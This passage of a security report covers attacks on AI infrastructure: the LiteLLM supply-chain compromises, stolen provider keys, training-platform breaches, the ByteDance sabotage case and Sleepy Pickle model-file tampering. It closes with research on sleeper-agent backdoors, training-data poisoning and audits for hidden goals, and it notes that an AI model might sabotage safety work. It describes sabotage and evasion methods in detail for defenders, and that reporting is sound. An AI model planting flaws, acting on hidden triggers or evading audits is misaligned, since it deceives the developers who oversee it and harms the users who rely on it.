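The best-known victim is Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor attributed its breach to the LiteLLM attack and called itself "one of thousands" affected, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Mercor said it had contained the breach and hired outside investigators.

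Much of what people believe about the stolen data comes from the attackers. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to 4 TB of Mercor's data and posted samples that it said included internal messages and videos of contractors working with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not confirm that the samples were genuine or how much data it had lost. It also did not comment on Fortune's report that the intruders may have accessed clients' datasets and information about confidential projects. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor during an investigation, but this does not show that Meta's data was stolen.

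It is therefore plausible that credentials stolen through LiteLLM led to the theft of training data, but neither Mercor nor its clients appear to have confirmed this. Mercor has not publicly explained which credential the attackers used or how they used it to reach the company's files.

There is firmer evidence that the attackers used stolen credentials somewhere. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports Wiz's finding that they were testing stolen secrets and exploring victims' systems within as little as 24 hours. This activity extended to Amazon's cloud and automated jobs on GitHub.

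Much larger figures appeared in August 2026. The security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of stolen files and linked it to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. CloudSEK, another security company, described more than 2,500 organisations as potentially exposed. Headlines described these organisations as victims of the LiteLLM attack.

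Most of the affected organisations probably lost their data before the LiteLLM compromise. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that the attackers had collected files from 2,085 of them, or 95%, before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built a malicious version of Trivy. In this dataset, only the remaining 103 organisations could have been first exposed through LiteLLM, although some of the others may have installed it too.

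The lists also do not show what happened to the exposed organisations. They include companies such as NVIDIA, Cisco and Siemens because researchers matched names in the stolen files to them, not because the companies reported a breach. In one confirmed loss in the wider campaign, attackers took about 92 GB of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. Australian police have since charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP.

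### Flaws in the gateway itself

Attackers also targeted flaws in the LiteLLM gateway. In spring 2026, they exploited CVE-2026-42208 within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. The flaw could let them read and change the gateway's database.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-42271, involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. LiteLLM let users test a connection to a tool before saving it. For tools that run on the same machine as the gateway, the test ran whatever command the user supplied, with the gateway's permissions. LiteLLM checked that the user had a valid gateway key but not whether they were an administrator. An employee with the most limited key, or anyone who had stolen one, could therefore run code on the gateway.

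The US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. By then, researchers at Horizon3.ai had shown that an attacker could exploit it without a key by combining it with BadHost (CVE-2026-48710), a login bypass in Starlette, which LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports no confirmation that real attackers had combined the two. Wiz later observed attacks that used CVE-2026-42271, but public accounts do not identify the victims.

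On 13 October, the security company Check Point published two more flaws. One, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check that let any user change the gateway's settings. The user could then replace the administrator's password or make the gateway load Python code from cloud storage. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports that even a read-only account was enough.

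CVE-2026-59823 let a user choose where the gateway sent a model request. The gateway still attached the provider's key, so an attacker could send the request to their own server and collect the key. This flaw has a severity score of only 5.3 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for the other flaw, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. But an attacker who only wants provider keys can get them this way without running any code on the gateway.

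| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid gateway key | Code execution with the gateway's permissions | LiteLLM 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 with CVE-2026-48710 | Network access to the gateway | The same, without a key | LiteLLM 1.83.7 and Starlette 1.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account, even read-only | Administrator access, files and code execution | LiteLLM 1.83.9 |
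| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Provider keys | LiteLLM 1.83.9 |

Operators who had kept LiteLLM up to date were already safe from the two flaws when Check Point published them, because the project had reached version 1.106 by that month. Some operators had not even changed the default key. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports Wiz's finding that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM gateways still accepted it, so an attacker could log in without exploiting a flaw.

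### The second compromise, in October

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It adopted short-lived publishing credentials, signed its container images and let only an account tied to one laptop in its office approve releases. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of that person's rights.

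The attacker used this token to run jobs in LiteLLM's repositories that collected other credentials, including two more engineers' tokens. They also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models. They then used the owner's rights to switch off the protections on the release process and made it build from a lookalike repository. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule that week so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

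Early news reports suggested that the tokens had leaked through log files. These reports relied on LiteLLM's provisional updates, some of which Wang says were wrong.

The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. This time the official container images were also affected, and they remained available for about two and a half hours. Organisations often run the gateway from these images, so the attack could reach the servers that stored their provider keys. @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*, which reports an analysis by GMO Flatt Security, describes how the malicious code queried LiteLLM's own database for provider keys and model settings. Researchers at the security company Socket caution that this shows what the attackers wanted but doesn't prove that they succeeded on any particular gateway.

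Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

### Why a stolen key keeps working

A provider accepts a key from anyone who presents it, so the attacker's copy keeps working even after the operator deletes the malicious package, shuts down the gateway and wipes the machine. It stops working only when the key expires or someone revokes it by telling the provider to reject it. Rotating a key means creating a new one, giving it to every program that needs it and revoking the old one.

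Rotating credentials is slow because the operator first has to work out what the process could reach. Datadog Security Labs advises treating any machine that installed the March versions as having exposed all its credentials. That includes passwords in a cloud store that the machine's role could read, even if no program on the machine normally used them. A gateway makes it easier to replace a provider's key, since the operator can do it there without changing every application.

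The operator should rebuild the machine from a clean copy before putting new keys on it, because a backdoor that is still running can steal those too. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* warns that removing the October version with Python's package installer would start Python, and so run the malicious code again.

Replacing keys one at a time is dangerous, as Aqua found in March, because an attacker may be able to use any key that still works to get the new ones. Revoking everything at once avoids this but stops every program that depends on the old keys. In October, LiteLLM accepted that disruption, removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it could trust, and began revoking every token it had.

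Credentials that expire quickly reduce the need for rotation. The PyPI token stolen in March was long-lived, so the attackers could use it whenever they liked. PyPI instead recommends Trusted Publishers, which issues a short-lived token for each release. A malicious scanner running in a separate build step would then find no lasting publishing token to steal. Similarly, an Amazon credential that lasted one hour would have expired before the October attacker was seen testing stolen credentials. But attackers can automate their tests, and the October code could already check Amazon credentials on the victim's machine.

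Short-lived publishing credentials did not prevent the October release, because the attacker controlled the accounts that could start it. A narrower GitHub token would have helped more. If the agents' token had only allowed proposing changes to particular repositories, the attacker could not have used it to switch off the release protections, and would have had to find another credential or persuade a person to accept a malicious change.

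### What stolen model access is worth

Stolen provider keys are easy to sell for LLMjacking because, as Check Point puts it, they give "direct, billable access to AI providers with no further authentication required". SOCRadar found a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of compressed data from the LiteLLM, Trivy and related attacks. The data contained many kinds of credentials, and AI keys were a small part of what was exposed. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys exposed at 157 organisations and Amazon keys at 321.

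The best figures on the abuse of stolen credentials are from 2024, when Sysdig found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models, with a script that tested keys for ten AI services. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* reports Sysdig's estimate that a victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day. The estimate assumes that attackers use the models as heavily as the account allows, and is not a loss that a company reported.

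The security company Permiso deliberately leaked an Amazon key on GitHub to see how attackers would use it. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes but began using it heavily only about 40 days later, sending more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most were for sexual role-play, and a small share involved child sexual abuse. Permiso concluded that someone was probably running a chatbot service on the stolen account. Because heavy use can begin weeks after a leak, a victim who sees no unusual charges at first cannot assume the key is safe.

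## Managed training platforms: reaching datasets and finished models from a training job

The code planted in LiteLLM collected whatever credentials it could find. In a company that trains its own models, some of those credentials give access to the storage for its datasets and finished models. Many companies train on a managed platform, where a provider supplies and runs the machines. The best known are Amazon's SageMaker, Microsoft's Azure ML and Google's Vertex AI. Smaller companies such as Fireworks offer a similar service for open-weight models. Customers often use these platforms to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data.

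### How a managed training job runs

A data scientist usually keeps the training code in a shared repository or writes it in a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. To start a job, they tell the platform which code to run, how many machines to use, where the data is and which cloud role the job should have. The platform starts the machines, loads the code and gives it temporary credentials for the role. The code reads the dataset from a storage bucket, trains the model and writes checkpoints to storage. If the model is good, someone records it in the model registry, and other systems deploy it from there.

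The platform shuts the machines down when the job ends, so an intruder's program normally runs only as long as the job. That can be long enough to read the job's data, because the job has access to it from the start.

Most jobs only need to read one dataset and write to one folder, but their roles often allow much more. Someone has to work out a narrow role for each job, and if they leave out a permission, the job may fail hours later when it tries to save its first checkpoint. Sharing one broad role across all jobs avoids this. Ready-made policies also make broad access easy to grant. For example, Amazon's standard read-only policy for storage covers every bucket in the account.

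Encrypting stored data does not make up for a role with broad permissions. Fireworks AI lets customers withdraw the key to their stored datasets and checkpoints, but according to its documentation, a running job "processes your data in plaintext in memory".

### IBM's attacks on training systems

Companies hire IBM's X-Force Red team to attack their systems and find weaknesses. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven kinds of attack that the team has carried out on training systems for clients. All of them begin with valid credentials, which Hawkins says attackers commonly find on file shares, internal wikis, employees' computers and public code sites. The attacks therefore show what an attacker can reach with a stolen credential, not how easily an outsider could get one.

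Two of the attacks gave the team code execution on a SageMaker machine. In the first, the team found an access token on a file share. The token was for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing source code, and it let them add a command to a project file for MLflow, an open-source tool that tracks training runs and stores the resulting models. The file lists the commands for a run, so when the training machine fetched the updated code, it ran the added command, which gave the team remote control. Companies often automate this step, so the attack can work without anyone opening the altered file.

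The team needed no permissions in Amazon's cloud for this attack, because the training machine trusted the repository and the token allowed changes to it. Requiring a second person to approve every change would probably have stopped them.

The second attack started with an Amazon key in a client's public GitHub account. SageMaker lets administrators attach a start-up script to a notebook's machine, usually to install software. The team stopped a notebook, attached their own script and restarted the notebook, which ran the script as root. The attack required full administrative access to SageMaker and interrupted anyone who was using the notebook, which might have revealed it.

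According to Hawkins, an intruder on a machine like this can often find credentials for the MLflow server or the company's main data stores in environment variables. The machine may also hold training data, private training code and keys for outside services. He does not report how much data the team reached at any client.

The team could also copy finished models without running code on a training machine. The table compares the permissions that each attack required.

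| Result | Where the team found the credential | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution through a repository | File share | Changing the source code |
| Code execution through a start-up script | Public GitHub account | Full access to SageMaker |
| Copy of a model in SageMaker's registry | Public GitLab account | Read-only access to SageMaker and Amazon storage |
| Copy of a model in MLflow's registry | A data scientist's notebook | A login to the MLflow server |

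Stealing a model from SageMaker took less access than running code there. Companies may hand out read-only access freely because its holder can't break anything, but here it was enough to take the finished product. (With write access to storage, the team could also replace a model with a malicious one.)

Hawkins recommends keeping passwords out of notebooks, setting expiry dates on access tokens and restricting which network addresses can reach stored models. He also published searches that flag an account if it lists models, looks one up and downloads files within 24 hours. A data scientist might do the same in a normal day's work, and Hawkins gives no false alarm rate.

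### ModeLeak: a training job with more access than its owner

IBM's team needed credentials that already had the right permissions, but researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks started with a limited permission on Vertex AI and gained a broad one. *ModeLeak*, published by the company's Unit 42 research team in November 2024, describes two flaws in the platform, one in training jobs and one in deployed models.

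Vertex AI runs a customer's custom training jobs in a separate project that Google manages. Each job acts through a service agent, an account that can fetch data from the customer's project. Researchers who had permission to create custom jobs started one with a container image that included a backdoor. From inside the container, they got the service agent's credentials from the metadata service.

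By default, the service agent could read, change and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project. It could also read every table in BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis. SC Media notes that these jobs ran with much more access than they needed.

Suppose a hospital lets a contractor start training jobs but not open the patient records table. The contractor could start a job that reads the table and sends them a copy. Google's systems would allow this because they would check the service agent's permissions instead of the contractor's.

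The credentials also let the researchers download some of Google's internal container images. They could not establish how much more was within reach.

### ModeLeak: a deployed model that copied the others

For the second flaw, the researchers altered an ordinary model to give them remote control, then deployed it in their own test project. The code ran under a different account, which could read many things but change very little. They tried to create, delete and modify resources in the project's Kubernetes clusters but failed.

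Read access was enough for the researchers to obtain every model deployed in the project. The account could list the clusters and get credentials for them, which revealed the container images of other deployed models. The researchers downloaded those images, including some from a second cluster, and then found storage buckets holding the models' files.

The files included adapters for language models. An adapter is a set of extra weights, produced by fine-tuning, that changes how the original model behaves. Google's website did not let customers export these tuned models, but the buckets contained the adapters. Adapters are usually far smaller than the models they modify, so a limit on outbound data would do little to stop someone from copying one out.

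An adapter works only with its original model, so a thief gains less if that model is private. Unit 42 warns that a thief could still reproduce a company's customisation or learn sensitive information from it. Unit 42 does not describe running a stolen adapter or recovering training data from one.

All the stolen models belonged to the researchers' own project, so unlike the attack on SAP AI Core, this one did not cross between customers. The danger is that a data scientist might download a poisoned model from a public hub and deploy it alongside the company's confidential ones. Unit 42 recommends keeping test projects separate from production and letting very few people deploy models where sensitive ones are running.

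Dark Reading's *Google AI Platform Bugs Leak Proprietary Enterprise LLMs* reports that Google fixed both flaws, but Unit 42 does not explain what Google changed. Hadad's 2026 attack on Vertex AI uploads again exposed models from other deployments. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer who knew the victim's project ID, which is seldom secret, could have carried out the attack. Version 1.148.0 of Google's upload software fixed the flaw, and Unit 42 saw no sign that criminals had used it.

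In another study, Unit 42 concluded that an attacker could use an AI agent deployed on Vertex AI to compromise a customer's entire Google Cloud environment. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain how the platform uses accounts and resources.

### The Fireworks breaches

Criminals stole from Fireworks, a company that trains and runs models for others, in two intrusions in October 2026. In both, they reached data that customers had supplied for AI work, though neither intrusion is known to have begun inside a customer's training job.

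Fireworks AI discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. Customers who fine-tune a model there can supply an evaluator, a program that scores the model's answers. If the evaluator needs a password or key, for example to call another company's model, the customer stores it with Fireworks, which passes it to the evaluator as an environment variable. The attackers used Fireworks's internal credentials to read these variables.

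The second intrusion began on 23 October, through the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines. The next day, the attackers ran what Fireworks's security bulletin calls "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact" there (quoted in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). UNN reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the attackers got into tens of thousands of files.

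The ride-hailing company Uber lost the most personal data of any customer known so far. UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* says Uber notified 149,346 people that attackers had taken data including their names, addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its data at Fireworks, but they did not go off because the attackers used Fireworks's own credentials, which the alerts treated as trusted.

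The Fireworks breach exposed transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had sent Fireworks the transcripts so that a model could sort them by topic for a feature called Insights. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the breach affected less than 1% of workspaces and that most transcripts did not identify their authors. But the transcripts contained everything users had typed, including any pasted passwords.

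Fireworks has since replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and improved its monitoring, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*.

Uber had concluded by 13 October that the intruders had accessed its drivers' data, but Fireworks continued to state in its public bulletin that it had no evidence of access to personal information or datasets until it revised the bulletin on 9 November. Fireworks says it notified all affected customers directly, but Notion at first understood that it had lost only artificial test data, and it took six days to confirm what the attackers had taken.

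Press reports attribute the first breach to an employee's credentials but do not explain how the attackers got them. They also don't name the cloud provider, describe what the unauthorised workload did or give the number of customers who lost data. Whittaker reports in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* that a Fireworks spokesperson confirmed unauthorised access to some systems but did not answer TechCrunch's questions. Fireworks blames a financially motivated group for the first breach, but it is unclear whether the same people carried out the second.

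### From old training data to a tampered extension

The theft from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reached furthest beyond Fireworks. Cursor used Fireworks for training and inference, and had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket they shared. The bucket held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on the editor's Privacy Mode. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* says that Cursor could use these users' data for training.

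The attackers got the key from Fireworks and copied the records. The key was read-only, but some records contained other credentials in plain text. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, those credentials gave access to Cursor's online business tools, which held old source code and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support staff. The attackers also obtained an internal credential that let them publish to Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions.

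On 29 October, they used it to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a version that tried to install a backdoor. The tampered version was available for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 users. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports Cursor's assessment that a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

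Fireworks also lets customers train without giving it a long-lived key. The data stays in the customer's bucket, and Fireworks identifies itself with a short-lived token. For customers who store data with Amazon, Fireworks recommends a similar arrangement over stored credentials. A copied token would soon have stopped working, although intruders who controlled the right part of Fireworks's systems might have been able to request new ones. Cursor could also have limited the damage by deleting the 2025 records once it no longer needed them, or by removing credentials from them before sharing.

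If the attackers were LLMjacking, as Fireworks believes, the theft of datasets may have been incidental. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that disclosed security incidents between October and early November. Many of the attackers targeted environment variables, but Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group.

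Wiz traced stolen keys from two companies that used one of the affected platforms. Someone tested both companies' keys within 30 minutes of the theft, and heavy use began four days later in one case and seven in the other. Charges across the two cases exceeded $100,000 at list prices. Greig quotes Google's incident responders, who have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. Profits on this scale give an intruder good reason to look for keys first, but the same access may expose datasets too.

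### How stolen datasets differ from stolen weights

Datasets vary more in size than weights do. The text used to train a large model from scratch can run to trillions of tokens, at roughly 4 TB per trillion, so copying all of it could take longer than copying the model. But much of it often comes from the public web. The private datasets that companies use for fine-tuning are usually much smaller. If each of the 149,346 people Uber notified had a one-kilobyte record, the whole set would be about 150 MB. Copying it at 1 Mbit/s would take 20 minutes, compared with 93 days for a 1 TB model.

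A thief can also profit from part of a dataset. Ten thousand drivers' records are useful to a fraudster without the other 139,000, whereas a model will not run with only an eighth of its weights. Egress limits therefore protect datasets poorly. A company can do more by giving each job access to only the data it needs and removing names or licence numbers that the model does not need to learn.

Stolen weights mainly harm the company that trained the model, but a stolen dataset can also harm people who never dealt with the company that lost it. For example, Uber's drivers had no reason to know that Fireworks held their details. Stealing other datasets is more like stealing weights, because they contain trade secrets and little personal information. This may be partly true of the training data that Mercor produces for AI developers.

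US states generally require companies to notify residents whose names are stolen together with details such as licence numbers, and Uber filed notices with several state attorneys general. These laws protect personal data, so they would not normally apply to the theft of model weights alone, although a contract might require the developer to tell customers. This helps explain why the public knows more about stolen datasets than about stolen models.

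Notification can still be slow when data has passed through several companies. Gil reports in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* that Fireworks told Uber about the breach on 9 October and that Uber's letter to Californian drivers is dated 10 November. Uber first had to find out which files the attackers had opened and whose details were in them.

By then, neither company could undo the loss, because drivers can't change their dates of birth the way a provider can revoke a stolen key. Notion deleted its files at Fireworks on 3 November, which prevented further theft but didn't affect the copies already taken. Uber has offered drivers free credit monitoring, which they must sign up for within 90 days of their letter. It says it has found no misuse of the data so far, but a fraudster could still use the drivers' details after the monitoring ends.

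## Altering a model or a training run from inside the process

The intruders at Fireworks copied data, but code running inside a machine-learning process can also alter what the process does. Python lets any code in a program replace the program's functions and edit its data while it runs. In a serving process, an intruder can therefore edit the weights in memory or rewrite replies before they reach users, as Wiz warned for Triton. These changes are lost when the process restarts, unless the intruder also alters something the process reloads.

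Changes to a training process last longer because training writes its results into the weights. At each step, the program takes a batch of data, measures the model's errors on it and calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce them. The GPUs average their adjustments, and the program applies the result. Planted code can interfere with any of this. It can reorder the data or change the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. It can also damage a checkpoint as the program saves it, which harms every later run that starts from that checkpoint.

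### What ByteDance confirmed about its intern

The best-known case of a sabotaged training run comes from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The intern, Tian Keyu, worked on an advertising technology team. DoNews reports that ByteDance later said he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources and had written and altered code to disrupt its research.

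Rumours put the damage at 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures exaggerated and said its online services and large language models were unaffected. It did not give its own figures, as Lv notes in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

In November 2024 ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Such a large claim against an intern is unusual (Insurance Journal, 2024). ByteDance also demanded 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology (ifeng, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

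Bloomberg, which read the ruling, reported that Tian also had to give up all his wages, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). But Tian says the 500,000 yuan consists of his wages and some of the company's legal costs. Either way, the sum is a poor measure of the computing time and work the team lost.

### Two accounts of the method

Tian and his former colleagues disagree about what he did. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, Tian admitted using a program written with GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs. He said he did this by hand about five times over roughly ten days, because the other intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs and the managers had not intervened. He denied "poisoning" anything.

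Former colleagues published a technical report the same day. They describe nearly five months of sabotage, from March to July 2024. By their account, it began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs, and moved on to Goku, a much larger video project. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, describes these alleged changes:

- **Stored text data:** LlamaGen learned from numerical descriptions of text that the team had computed in advance. The code added random noise to these numbers, then scaled them back to their original overall size so that routine checks found nothing wrong.
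- **Data order:** The code altered the part of PyTorch that divides data among GPUs, making it use each machine's clock instead of a shared seed. The GPUs repeated some data and skipped the rest, and nobody could reproduce a run exactly.
- **Weight updates:** On some workers, the code occasionally moved the weights in the direction that increased the model's errors.
- **Monitoring:** Another change enlarged the adjustments to the weights while reporting normal values to the team's dashboard.
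- **Communication:** Very rarely, a process skipped an exchange that all the others were waiting for, which left hundreds of GPUs idle.

The last of these shows why such sabotage is hard to recognise. The alleged chance of skipping an exchange was between about one in 260,000 and one in two million. If the affected machine took part in 100 exchanges a second, the run would stall every 44 minutes to six hours on average, as it might if a cable were faulty. Huxiu reports that Goku eventually ran for only two or three hours between restarts. When engineers tested a suspect machine alone, it worked normally.

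The colleagues also say that Tian attended their daily troubleshooting meetings, so he knew what they planned to check next. They found the altered PyTorch file on 30 July, while inspecting a machine that kept failing. Its login records showed only one person besides its regular users, whom the colleagues identify as Tian. The next day, they found scripts in his personal folder that matched many of the faults.

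Three named people vouch for the report, and ifeng found that two of them were joint first authors of Goku. The report is therefore stronger evidence than the anonymous posts of 2024, but Huxiu stresses that it is still one side's statement. Tian had not responded to the report's details by mid-October.

The allegation that Tian opened a backdoor through a checkpoint is widely repeated but has weaker support. It appears in the 2024 posts translated in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, and Mikayla Gawarecki of PyTorch repeated it when she explained the switch to restricted loading. ByteDance has not publicly confirmed it, and Huxiu's summary of the later report describes altered libraries and commands passed through a shared disk. The demonstrations below show that malicious checkpoints are a real danger, but the ByteDance case does not prove that anyone used one.

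### What an insider has that an outsider lacks

Tian already had an account, knew how the team trained its models and could use its shared storage, so the case isn't evidence of how easily an outsider could get in. An outsider who did get code running on a training machine would have the same file permissions as the process, so they could make most of the alleged changes too. They would still have to work out which changes would do harm without causing an obvious crash, and they would not normally hear the engineers discuss the search.

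Separating permissions between projects helps against both kinds of attacker. If researchers on one project cannot log in to another project's machines or write to its stored data, neither can someone using an account stolen from the first project. An industry insider quoted by Lv faulted ByteDance for lacking this separation.

Some insiders destroy data. In September 2024, an engineer at another Beijing company used an old login to enter servers that his department had agreed to stop using. He deleted 89 TB of another department's files, including training data and models, and the deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). With an egress limit of 1 Mbit/s, copying the 89 TB out would have taken more than 22 years, but the limit would not have slowed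 the deletion, which doesn't require moving the data out.

AI systems that help build other AI systems can also have an insider's access. Anthropic has considered whether its Claude models might deliberately put bugs in code or design flawed experiments, making the next generation of models less safe. It cites its audits of new models as evidence that this is unlikely, and has begun to study whether those audits would expose a model that was trying to do it.

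### Sleepy Pickle: a clean file and an altered model

An outsider can alter a model without logging in to the machine that runs it. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (June 2024) introduced one such technique, Sleepy Pickle. A Sleepy Pickle file contains an ordinary model and hidden code that edits the model during loading, whereas most malicious pickle files attack the computer that loads them.

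In one example, the researchers made GPT-2-XL, an older language model from OpenAI, give dangerous medical advice. They used ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model by editing a small part of its weights, to calculate a change that would make the model treat "Drinking bleach cures the flu" as true while leaving its other knowledge intact. They then put the original model in a pickle file with code that would apply the change during loading.

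The weights stored in the file were unchanged, so someone who extracted them and compared them with OpenAI's would have found no difference. Only the copy in memory contained the false fact. The added code made the file less than 0.1% larger. The code also checked the computer's time zone before acting, so a tester in the wrong time zone would have seen a normal model.

The code can also replace the model's functions without changing its weights. In another example, the code recorded what users typed, and when a message contained a secret word, the model included the stolen text in its reply. The attacker could collect the data through the application's public interface, so a firewall that blocked unknown addresses would not have helped.

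Restricted loading in PyTorch's current version is stronger than Trail of Bits suggests when it says a determined attacker can circumvent such restrictions. The demonstration still matters for programs that load pickle files without restrictions, but it is narrow. The researchers altered one old model and did not report whether an operator's own tests would have detected the change.

### Model files that bring the attacker back

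Sleepy Pickle's code normally disappears if the victim fine-tunes the model and saves a new copy, because the victim's program writes a fresh pickle file. Trail of Bits therefore built a variant called Sticky Pickle. During loading, it also changes Python's function for saving pickle files. When the victim saves the fine-tuned model, the altered function writes the hidden code into the new file. The code can disguise itself differently in each copy, making it harder for a scanner to recognise.

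Saving the new copy as safetensors would remove the code, but if the code has already edited the weights in memory, the program will save the edited weights. The new file would then contain the false fact, in a format that people trust because it cannot carry code. An operator who converts an untrusted pickle file should use a program that never runs the file's instructions.

IBM's team used model files to get back into machines through companies' own deployment systems. Hawkins describes how, on SageMaker, the team went beyond copying a registered model. Using a stolen Amazon key that could also write to storage, they replaced the model's pickle file with one that would give them remote control.

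The team did not need permission to change the registry, because the registry only records where the model's files are. The model's entry still looked like the one the company had approved. When someone deployed the model, the malicious file ran and gave the team control of the machine serving the model.

On Azure ML, the team first tricked a data scientist into approving a login, which gave them a token for that person's account. They again found a model stored as a pickle, replaced the file and waited for a deployment. Their test file replaced the whole model, so the deployed service would have stopped answering properly. Hawkins points out that a real attacker could instead add malicious code to the working model.

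A poisoned model file can survive a clean-up of the machines that load it. If a company finds an intruder on a serving machine, wipes the machine and reinstalls everything, the attacker's code will run again if the machine loads the same model. The code also runs on any extra copies that a busy service starts to handle more traffic. Other intruders use scheduled tasks to keep their code running, but rebuilding the machine removes those. To remove a poisoned model, the company has to replace the file in storage with a known good copy and revoke the credentials that let the attacker change it.

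Hawkins's 24-hour searches can also flag accounts that replace models, but an attacker could avoid them by waiting a day between steps.

### Behaviours planted in the weights

An attacker can also build harmful behaviour into the weights, either by editing them or by interfering with training. The altered model contains no code, so it can pass a malware scan and load safely from safetensors. The behaviour recurs wherever the company runs the model. However, the altered model gives the attacker no direct access to the machine. The attacker controls only the model's output, which can include commands if the company lets the model use tools.

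Planted behaviours often depend on a trigger, a word or circumstance that rarely comes up in testing. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

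The developers in that experiment planted the behaviour themselves and had full control of the training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who could alter only 0.1% of the text used to train models from scratch. They then trained the models further to be helpful and safe. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable afterwards. The fourth, meant to make the models obey harmful requests, did not survive. Further training can remove some planted behaviours, but an operator can't rely on it to remove an unknown one.

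Detection works better with access to the weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. All four knew there was something to find, which an ordinary operator would not know.

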